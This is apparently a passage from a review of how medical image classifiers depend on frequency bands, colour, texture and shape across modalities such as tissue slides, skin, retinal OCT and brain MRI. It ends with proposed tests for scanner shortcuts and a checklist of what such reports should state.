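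Removing the lowest component resembles a standard method of stain correction. *Classification of breast cancer histology images using transfer learning* (2018) describes Reinhard's method, which converts the image to a colour scale that separates brightness from colour and then matches each channel's mean and standard deviation to those of a target image. Removing the lowest component is roughly equivalent to matching the means. The preprocessing used by Şirin and colleagues doesn't match the means on its own, because it subtracts one average for the whole training set and so preserves differences between images.

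The ViT-Small results allow a check. If most of the gain comes from evening out colour, removing only the lowest component should achieve nearly all of it. Averaged over the six settings, accuracy was as follows:

| Lowest components removed | Accuracy on bowel tissue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.827 |
| 8 | 0.822 |

The largest gain was 4.2 points, and 3.6 of them came from removing the average colour. Similarly, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on photographs of the ground rose from 0.690 to 0.760 after the first step and never exceeded 0.768. Most of the benefit didn't require removing broad shading within the image, which supports the idea that the method works largely as brightness or stain correction.

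Two other experiments fit this explanation. Removing low frequencies from only the brightness channel or only the colour channels worked less well than removing them from all channels. Stronger staining changes both brightness and colour, so you would expect to have to correct both. Removing low frequencies from the whole image also generally worked better than removing them from small blocks, which also destroys much of the broad pattern of light and dark tissue.

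The 40% gain on damaged images came from fog, which mostly changes broad brightness. In both versions of the test, the group removed the low frequencies after adding the fog, which also removed part of the fog. The gain therefore doesn't show how much more robust the network itself had become. Under blur, which hardly changes average brightness, removing low frequencies helped in some cases and hurt in others.

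#### Colour can be a real sign

Stain correction removes a shortcut if average colour predicts the label only because of which laboratory prepared the slide. But average colour can also reflect the tissue. Cancerous nuclei often contain more DNA, which takes up more haematoxylin, so a tumour can look bluer than healthy tissue.

In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) measured how well images can be classified from colour alone. They reduced each image to colour statistics, similar to the information that pixel shuffling preserves, and trained simple classifiers on them. The best one identified nine types of colorectal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 11% for guessing. Nine numbers per image (the mean, spread and skew of each colour channel) were enough for 70%.

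Staining differences are unlikely to account for all of this. The tissue images come from the NCT-CRC-HE-100K collection and had already been colour-normalised with Macenko's method, according to *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026). Fat, muscle and mucus also have different compositions and take up the stains differently. The evidence on cancer is less consistent. On one set of breast images, colour separated benign from malignant tissue with a balanced accuracy of 89% at 100× magnification but only 39% at 200×, which is worse than guessing.

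Average colour in the SPIDER images is therefore probably a mixture of real information and staining differences. Removing it helped, but this doesn't show which part the networks had been using. A direct test would compare four ResNet-50s:

| Training and test images | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The starting accuracy |
| Corrected by a standard stain method | How much ordinary correction gains |
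| Average colour removed | Whether the mean alone accounts for that gain |
| Stain-corrected, with further low frequencies removed | Whether a low-frequency shortcut remains after correction |

If stain correction also raised accuracy to about 0.88 and further filtering added nothing, there would be little reason to infer a separate low-frequency shortcut. The researcher should then repeat the comparison on slides from other laboratories. Şirin and colleagues tested the tissue networks on simulated faults but not on slides from a new laboratory, so their study hasn't shown that relying on low frequencies fails in practice.

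#### Pathology foundation models

The group also tested Hibou-L, a network pretrained on pathology images alone, and CONCH, which was pretrained on pathology images and text. Each has about 300 million weights, around twelve times as many as the ResNet-50. The group kept those weights fixed and trained only a final layer for the 14 tissue categories.

| Network | Accuracy, normal images | After removing low frequencies |
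|---|---|---|
| Hibou-L | 0.90 | Stable at first, then falls |
| CONCH | 0.82 | Falls sharply |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.84 | Rises to 0.88 |

Şirin and colleagues conclude that Hibou-L can make up for the missing information and CONCH can't. The result for Hibou-L is convincing for mild filtering, since its existing features still worked. CONCH's drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because its feature-extracting layers had never trained on filtered images, whereas the ResNet-50 had trained on them from the beginning. When only the last layer is retrained, as here, low accuracy could mean either that CONCH needs low frequencies or that the filtered images differ from its training images. Fine-tuning all of CONCH on the filtered images would help distinguish these two explanations.

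The small ResNet-50 nearly matched Hibou-L. This result is useful for a laboratory with 56,000 labelled images, as in the training set here, but less relevant to one with a few hundred, because training from scratch usually works poorly with so few.

### A procedure for testing a suspected shortcut

Suppose a hospital has two CT scanners and wants to know whether its lung cancer classifier relies on the scanner's noise pattern. The test should start from that suspected cause, because a filter result alone has too many possible explanations.

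**The suspected cause should be correlated with the label.** If scanner A imaged 70% of the patients with cancer and 30% of those without it, predicting cancer from the scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.70. If each scanner imaged the same share of both groups, the scanner alone would not help predict cancer, and a different cause would be a better candidate.

Measuring a suspected shortcut's spectrum shows which frequency band it occupies. For a difference between two scanners, a tester can compare the average spectra of healthy patients' images from each scanner, in cycles per millimetre. Using only healthy patients ensures that the disease doesn't cause the difference. For a processing step, the tester can subtract the unprocessed image from the processed one and measure the spectrum of the result. The classifier can use the band only if it survives any resizing before the image reaches the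 classifier.

When no particular shortcut is suspected, grouping images by spectrum can suggest one. Halimi and colleagues found a group of American chest X-rays with unusual spectra. Their classifier detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.645 in this group, compared with 0.835 overall. Dividing the same images by age, sex or view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863. On Spanish X-rays, however, the AUC for the same condition was slightly higher in the group with unusual spectra.

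To test whether a classifier uses a scanner's mark in a frequency band, the team can rescale that band in scanner A's images to its average strength on scanner B, and do the reverse for scanner B's images. This changes the mark and keeps more of the anatomy than deleting the band. If healthy patients' scores rise when their images gain scanner A's pattern, the classifier responds to that pattern. As a matched control, the team can change another band by the same overall amount. The team can also add the pattern to training images at several strengths to find out whether a new design would learn it.

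**Test where the link is broken.** AUC compares pairs of patients, so the hospital's own data already contain some cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In this invented example, the scanner pattern raises the score by one standard deviation, and the classifier's AUC within each scanner is 0.81:

| Patients in the pair | Share of all pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same scanner | 42% | 0.81 |
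| Cancer on A, healthy on B | 49% | 0.94 |
| Cancer on B, healthy on A | 9% | 0.57 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.85 |

The overall AUC of 0.85 averages over pairs where the scanner helps the classifier and pairs where it misleads it, and the results for the two differ greatly. Recognising the scanner can't help when both images come from the same one, so the within-scanner AUC of 0.81 is the better estimate of how well the classifier detects the disease.

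The 9% of pairs with the reversed link may include only a few cancer patients, so their AUC needs a confidence interval. Scanner A may also receive patients with larger tumours, which would produce a similar table even if the classifier used no shortcut. Matching patients on tumour size reduces that problem. Testing at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners without regard to their suspected diagnosis would give the strongest confirmation, because the shortcut could still work at a second hospital with the same referral habits.

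## Comparing sensitivity across kinds of medical image

The tests described so far used different networks, image sizes and measures for each kind of image, so a drop of 0.20 may represent very different losses in performance on mammograms and on tissue slides. To compare them, a researcher needs to put the scores on a common scale and damage the images to a similar degree.

### Putting scores on one scale

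Guessing is right more often when there are fewer categories, so a classifier with two categories has less performance to lose than one with nine. The chance-corrected score that Burgert and colleagues use for patch shuffling allows for this. It gives 0 for guessing and 1 for no loss, as in this example:

| | Nine categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from guessing | 0.11 | 0.50 |
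| Accuracy on clean images | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Raw drop | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled score | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The raw drops differ twofold, but both classifiers lost about half of what they had learned.

Rescaled scores are unreliable when the clean score is poor. One network design in the study by Burgert and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.987 on eight types of blood cell and 0.445 on five grades of diabetic eye disease. An error of 0.02 in the accuracy on damaged images would change the rescaled score by 0.02 for the blood cells and by 0.08 for the eye disease.

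The chance level can also be wrong. DermaMNIST is a set of skin images in seven categories, and about two thirds of them show ordinary moles. A network that called every image a mole would be right 67% of the time. If the clean accuracy is 0.79 and the calculation uses 1/7 for chance, this network gets a rescaled score of 0.81 despite ignoring the image. Balanced accuracy avoids this error because always giving the same answer scores exactly 1/7.

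### Why equal settings are not equal tests

Most of these networks take images 224 pixels wide, whatever the images show. The same setting in pixels then has a different meaning for each kind of image:

| Setting | Chest X-ray, 400 mm wide | Tissue image, 0.112 mm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling on an 8 × 8 grid | Squares of 50 mm, large enough for a whole nodule | Squares of 0.014 mm, about one or two cell nuclei |
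| Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels | 3.6 mm | 0.001 mm |

It is fairer to set the damage relative to the size of the relevant feature, such as a tenth, a half and the whole of a typical lesion's width. Matching the settings in millimetres wouldn't help, since a 3.6 mm blur would turn the tissue image into a single colour. An 8 × 8 grid always cuts up a mole that fills half the frame, but often leaves a lung nodule whole. Lesion size also varies within a modality.

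The original resolution matters as well as the input size. The standard MedMNIST images are 28 pixels wide, though larger versions exist. If a researcher enlarges a 28-pixel image to 224 pixels, each original pixel becomes a block eight pixels wide. A smoothing filter with a 12-pixel window then spans only one and a half original pixels, so it has little texture to remove.

#### Matching the damage instead of the setting

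Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, propose comparing perturbations that make the categories equally hard to separate. They describe each image by the strength of its coarse and fine detail in 21 overlapping regions. Using clean images only, they find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the categories. They then compute

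$$J=\frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were distorted, and rises as separating them gets harder. At the same SDI, five CNNs tested on 800 photographs lost more accuracy from blur than from a distortion that bends the image. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

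The reversal is only partly due to the matching. Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with the bending distortion, which creates no seams. Before any matching, at one ordinary setting of each perturbation, the CNNs kept an average of 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Changing the perturbation had therefore already altered the order for most of the networks.

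The SDI has a further weakness for medical images, because measurements taken over the whole image may hardly change when a small lesion disappears. A researcher could match blur and shuffling more directly by training new classifiers and finding the strengths at which both distortions lower their AUC by the same amount. The researcher could then compare how much AUC the original classifier loses at those strengths.

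### One network design on five kinds of image

Burgert and colleagues made the most direct comparison between kinds of medical image. They trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each of five MedMNIST datasets, then tested it on images with shuffled patches, smoothed texture or no colour. They smoothed texture with a bilateral filter, as they had for photographs.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Balanced accuracy, clean | Effect of smoothing texture |
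|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue | 9 | 0.998 | Moderate |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells | 8 | 0.987 | Moderate |
| DermaMNIST | Skin | 7 | 0.544 | Small |
| RetinaMNIST | Retinal photographs | 5 | 0.445 | Small |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays | 2 | 0.705 | Not singled out |

The paper plots the scores on damaged images as curves and describes them in words. Shuffling patches generally did less harm on medical images than on photographs. Converting the images to grey lowered scores substantially on most datasets but had no effect on the chest X-rays, which were already grey.

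Smoothing had little effect on the two datasets with the lowest clean accuracy. Fine detail matters in retinal photographs, because retina specialists look for very small bleeds and swellings in the vessels, but a network with a balanced accuracy of only 0.445 may not have learned to use it.

#### Do medical classifiers rely on colour?

Burgert and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers rely more on colour than classifiers of photographs do. That conclusion depends heavily on which datasets they chose. MedMNIST has twelve sets of two-dimensional images, four in colour and eight in grey, and their comparison includes all four colour sets but only one grey set.

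If removing colour left a rescaled score of 0.40 on every colour set and 1 on every grey set, the average would be 0.52 over the five chosen sets but 0.80 over all twelve. The finding therefore covers skin, tissue, blood and retinal images, but not X-rays, CT, MRI or most ultrasound.

Even for colour images, the experiment measures how sensitive the networks are to changes in colour, not how much diagnostic information the colour holds. The networks were trained only on colour images, with random crops and flips but no colour changes, so grey images were unfamiliar. Swapping the red, green and blue channels keeps all the colour values but produces skin colours that no patient has, and it lowered performance on DermaMNIST more than removing colour did. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for part of the drop in performance. Retraining on grey images would show how large that part is.

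The groups also differed in pretraining, with four of the five photograph classifiers starting from ImageNet weights and the medical ones from random weights. Burgert and colleagues found that training the photograph classifiers from scratch too made them more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture, so some of the apparent difference between photographs and medical images comes from pretraining. Starting the medical classifiers from ImageNet weights left the overall pattern much the same, but made the blood-cell classifier more sensitive to shuffling and the tissue classifier more sensitive to smoothing.

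#### Fragile patterns in five modalities

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) also tests five MedMNIST datasets with the same experimental design, at 32 × 32 pixels. The researchers studied patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse. To isolate these patterns, they altered each training image just enough for a trained network to mistake it for a randomly chosen category, and gave it that category's label. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. A new network trained on them still had a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on unaltered tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% when detecting pneumonia in unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

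Adversarial training, which adds such altered images with their correct labels, makes a network rely less on fragile patterns. Mouton and colleagues tested both kinds of network on the simulated faults of MedMNIST-C. The last column applies the rescaling to their figures:

| Images | Training | Clean | Damaged | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, 9 categories | Normal | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0.18 |
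| Bowel tissue, 9 categories | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 0.53 |
| Retinal OCT, 4 categories | Normal | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0.05 |
| Retinal OCT, 4 categories | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 0.75 |

The normally trained networks had similar raw accuracies on damaged images, but the OCT network was barely better than guessing, while the tissue network kept about a sixth of its performance. This doesn't show that OCT is more fragile, because MedMNIST-C applies different faults to each kind of image. The effect of training is easier to interpret, since both networks for a modality were tested on the same faults. That effect was large enough to reverse the order of the two modalities, so a sensitivity score reflects the network and its training as much as the kind of image.

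#### The same tissue imaged in two ways

Patients, diseases and labels also differ between datasets. Oh and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing stained slides with infrared images of the same prostate tissue. They standardised the brightness of both kinds of image and applied the same 22 manipulations to each: seven octave filters, and five strengths each of shuffling, blur and colour change.

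They measured the change in the network's outputs instead of the fall in accuracy, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. It needs no labels or chance level, and it can detect changes too small to alter the chosen category. But it also counts changes that correct a mistake, and a network that gives extreme probabilities can have a higher score than one that gives less extreme ones with the same accuracy. A report that uses it should also give the accuracies.

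### Shape, texture and colour in skin images

Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, provide the retraining control that the colour result lacks, for skin. They used the ISIC archive, with 23,868 training images in eight categories, and D7P, a collection of 1,011 lesions in five. They also made a two-category version of each, with only moles and melanomas. From every image they produced versions that kept some features and removed others:

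- **Colour alone:** all the pixels in random order.
- **Shape alone:** the silhouette of the lesion.
- **Texture alone:** shuffled squares from a sketch of the image, without the squares that contain the lesion's border.
- **Texture and shape:** the whole sketch, without colour.

Other versions combined colour with shape or with texture. The researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way, with ten runs per condition.

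Colour was the most useful single feature in all the datasets. Shape was more useful than texture in D7P but less useful in ISIC. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the much larger ISIC training sets let the networks learn finer textures. If so, the ranking of features depends on the amount of training data, even within one modality.

Removing colour did less harm than its usefulness on its own would suggest, because texture and shape together made up for much of the loss. Skin classifiers may therefore use colour when it is available but not need it. The "colour" images also contain some information about the lesion's size, because pixel shuffling partly preserves it.

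Networks trained on normal images did badly on the altered versions, but retraining only the last layer recovered some of the lost performance. For D7P, this worked for colour but not for shape or texture alone. For the two-category ISIC data, it worked reasonably well for all three. The ISIC networks had therefore learned colour, shape and texture features that could be used separately, even though their original last layer didn't use them that way.

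#### Magnitudes and angles

Lucieri and colleagues also separated the magnitudes of the Fourier transform, which include the average colour, from its angles, which determine the positions of edges. The researchers replaced either the angles or the magnitudes with those of random noise, and retrained. For comparison, they did the same with Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-category subsets of ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with rescaled scores in brackets that take chance as 1 divided by the number of categories:

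| Images | Clean | Magnitudes only | Angles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, 8 categories | 85.93 | 52.94 (0.55) | 69.29 (0.77) |
| ISIC, 2 categories | 88.45 | 78.42 (0.74) | 80.78 (0.80) |
| D7P, 5 categories | 69.13 | 36.53 (0.34) | 45.45 (0.52) |
| D7P, 2 categories | 82.01 | 69.71 (0.62) | 67.66 (0.55) |
| Imagenette | 97.77 | 50.28 (0.46) | 91.98 (0.93) |
| Imagewoof | 92.53 | 26.86 (0.20) | 81.53 (0.87) |

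On photographs, the angles alone preserved nearly all the performance. On skin images, the angles preserved less, and in the ISIC data the magnitudes preserved more than on photographs. These results fit the importance of colour in dermoscopy. They don't show whether the information is at high or low frequencies, because every frequency has both a magnitude and an angle.

The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because the network had already trained on ImageNet, the source of both sets of photographs. The two-category D7P result is also doubtful. It is the only result in which magnitudes did better than angles, and the difference is about six of the 273 test lesions. D7P has 575 moles and 252 melanomas, so always answering "mole" would be right 69.5% of the time. If the figures are plain accuracies, neither altered version did clearly better than that.

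A common training method for making photograph classifiers more robust swaps the magnitudes between images, so that the network learns to rely on the angles. This method lowered accuracy on three of the four skin datasets, by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Swapping the angles instead raised accuracy on the two-category ISIC data from 88.45% to 89.23%, but brought no significant gain on the other three.

### Layers in retinal OCT scans

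*Facilitating deep learning through preprocessing of optical coherence tomography images* split each OCT scan into a low-frequency and a high-frequency image, using a cut-off that gave the two about equal signal strength. The study then fine-tuned four pretrained networks on each kind of image, using 5,718 scans that were either normal or showed one of three diseases.

The study reports an "AUC", but it is the area under a precision–recall curve and not the AUC used elsewhere here. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases found. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of scans in the category, which averages 0.25 over four categories. The figure of 0.372 for one low-frequency network is therefore above chance, though on the usual scale it would be below. Rescaled scores are in brackets:

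| Network | Original scans | High frequencies | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.687 | 0.765 (1.18) | 0.372 (0.28) |
| VGG19 | 0.680 | 0.778 (1.23) | 0.360 (0.26) |
| ResNet50 | 0.763 | 0.804 (1.08) | 0.482 (0.45) |
| Xception | 0.789 | 0.808 (1.04) | 0.425 (0.32) |

High-frequency images clearly helped both VGG networks, but the researchers considered the results for ResNet50 and Xception similar to those on the original scans. VGG16's gain shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 with more training scans, so the filter seems to help mainly simpler networks trained on little data. All four networks did much worse on low-frequency images. Because this drop didn't depend on the network's design, it is better evidence about the images themselves than the high-frequency gain is.

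The results by disease fit the anatomy. High frequencies show the boundaries between the thin layers of the retina, which all three diseases disturb. Low frequencies show the retina's overall contour, which changes most in diabetic macular oedema, where fluid makes the retina swell. With low frequencies, VGG16 scored 0.409 for that disease (guessing gives 0.13), but only 0.194 and 0.178 for the other two (guessing gives 0.14 and 0.13). A disease that mainly changes the contour might reverse the ranking of the two bands, even on the same scanner.

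### MRI, retinal photographs and ultrasound

Recent work on other modalities includes few frequency tests of classifiers. It does help to establish what a filter would remove.

#### Brain MRI

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, removed texture completely by turning scans into black-and-white images. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained a network on scans with and without the skull, and on black-and-white versions made at three brightness thresholds. These are the average accuracies:

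| Images | With skull | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | About 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

With the skull removed, discarding every shade of grey lowered performance by at most 3.5 points, so the contrast between grey and white matter was nearly unnecessary for this task. Saliency maps highlighted the outline of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the skull-removal software creates a shortcut there.

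The retraining results don't show whether the brain's outline is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, an artefact of the software or both. The disease shrinks the brain, which changes its outline and enlarges the spaces inside it, and the team chose thresholds that preserved this shrinkage. Applying one fixed mask to every brain would remove differences in the outer edge but keep those inside, so retraining on such images would help to distinguish these explanations.

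In brain MRI, low frequencies can also hold signs of disease. *FDP* (2025), which presents a method for finding abnormal scans, reports that diseased scans vary more than normal ones at the lowest frequencies but about equally at higher ones. MRI scanners can also add uneven shading at low frequencies, so a high-pass filter may remove both this shading and evidence of a large lesion.

#### Retinal photographs

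A retinal photograph shows a bright disc on a black background, and the size of the disc can indicate the diagnosis. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) found that the disc's radius in the FIVES collection was mostly 990–996 pixels in healthy images and about 975–985 in glaucoma and diabetic eye disease. The researchers attribute the difference to how the images were taken or processed. Spatial variation of this kind lowered the performance of all the pretrained classifiers they tested, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of the disc's size from the effects of its position or edge.

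Neither kind of filter would remove this cue, because the disc's area affects the low frequencies and its sharp edge contributes to all the others. Cropping every image to the same circle is a better control.

The low band of a retinal photograph also carries differences in lighting and camera colour. *PSScreen V2* (2025) randomly deletes low frequencies from a network's internal values during training to imitate differences between sources. This is reasonable if the disease appears in fine detail, but it doesn't test what a trained classifier uses.

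dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, studied blood vessels in retinal photographs and in microscope images of mouse brain. For their shuffling test they used only the microscope images, because most of the retinal vessels were too thin. They trained a network to decide whether squares of 9 × 9 pixels contained a vessel. Removing differences in brightness between squares did more harm than shuffling the pixels, but accuracy stayed fairly high even with both changes. In squares that include a vessel's edge, one reason may be that vessel and background still form two separate groups of brightness values. Finding vessels is also a different task from diagnosis, so the test is weak evidence about classifiers of retinal disease.

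#### Ultrasound

Fine detail in ultrasound images includes both speckle and the boundaries between tissues. *Noise-Aware Boundary-Enhanced Generative Learning for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction* (2026) points out that simple smoothing filters may blur the boundaries along with the speckle. If an ultrasound classifier does worse after low-pass filtering, it may have used a lesion's border, the speckle of the tissue or the speckle pattern of a particular machine. Tests that directly separate these possibilities are hard to find.

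### The evidence by modality

The table lists these results with the main ones from earlier sections. "Confidence" applies to the stated result, not to whether it would hold for other diseases in the same modality.

| Modality | Test | Design | Result | What the affected band or cue can carry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Low-pass filter | Test-time and retrained, with radiologists | Loss on microcalcifications remains after retraining | Calcium specks | Moderate: one institution, 26 malignant cases |
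| Chest X-ray | Pixel shuffling | Retrained | AUC of 0.57–0.63 from brightness alone in two large collections | Exposure and processing, but also fluid | Moderate |
| Lung CT | Planted denoising | Trained with the artefact, then tested with the link reversed | AUC falls as low as 0.01 | Scanner noise, small structures | Moderate: few training images |
| Skin | Colour, shape and texture isolated | Retrained | Colour is the most useful single feature | Pigment, lesion size, lighting | Moderate for ISIC, low for D7P |
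| Bowel tissue | Lowest frequencies removed | Retrained | Accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.88 | Stain strength, type of tissue | Moderate |
| Blood cells | Texture smoothed | Test-time only | Moderate drop | Granules, structure of the nucleus | Low: no retraining |
| Retinal OCT | Low and high bands separated | Retrained | High band is enough, low band is not | Retinal layers, speckle | Moderate: one cut-off |
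| Retinal photographs | Texture smoothed | Test-time only | Small drop | Tiny bleeds, fine vessels | Low: poor clean accuracy |
| Brain MRI | Reduced to black and white | Retrained | At most 3.5 points lost with the skull removed | Shrinkage, effects of skull removal | Moderate |
| Ultrasound | No direct frequency test of a classifier | – | – | Speckle, tissue boundaries | – |

Only the rows for blood cells and retinal photographs share the same test, design and measure, so the table can't rank the modalities by sensitivity. It is more useful for choosing a test, because it shows which real signs share a frequency band with which artefacts. The entries can also change with training. Şirin and colleagues found that networks trained without low frequencies became more vulnerable to high-frequency faults.

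### What a report must state

A reader can compare a result with others only if the report gives at least the following:

- **Images:** the width of the field in millimetres or micrometres, the original pixel size, the size at the network's input, and whether the images are in colour.
- **Disease:** the number of patients in each category and the range of lesion sizes.
- **Perturbation:** its type and strength in physical units, the shape of any filter mask, whether it came before or after resizing, and what happened to the mean brightness and contrast.
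- **Network:** the design, the pretraining data, the augmentations and the number of training runs.
- **Scores:** the measure, its chance level, and the clean and damaged values as well as any rescaled score.
- **Controls:** the results after retraining and under matched noise.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for the drop, from resampling patients.

All of this fits in a few lines. An invented entry for a chest X-ray classifier might read:

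> The classifier was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained in five runs, with random flips as the only augmentation. The images were grey X-rays with a 400 mm field and 0.2 mm pixels, reduced to 1,024 pixels wide. They came from 210 patients with nodules of 5–20 mm and 1,900 without nodules. Before resizing, the images were passed through a Gaussian low-pass filter with a 4 mm cut-off, which kept the mean intensity; contrast was not restored. AUC fell from 0.88 on clean images to 0.74 on filtered ones, a drop of 0.14 (95% interval 0.10–0.18). It was 0.83 with matched noise and 0.85 after retraining on filtered images. On a scale where chance (AUC 0.50) is 0 and the clean result is 1, the filtered result was 0.63.
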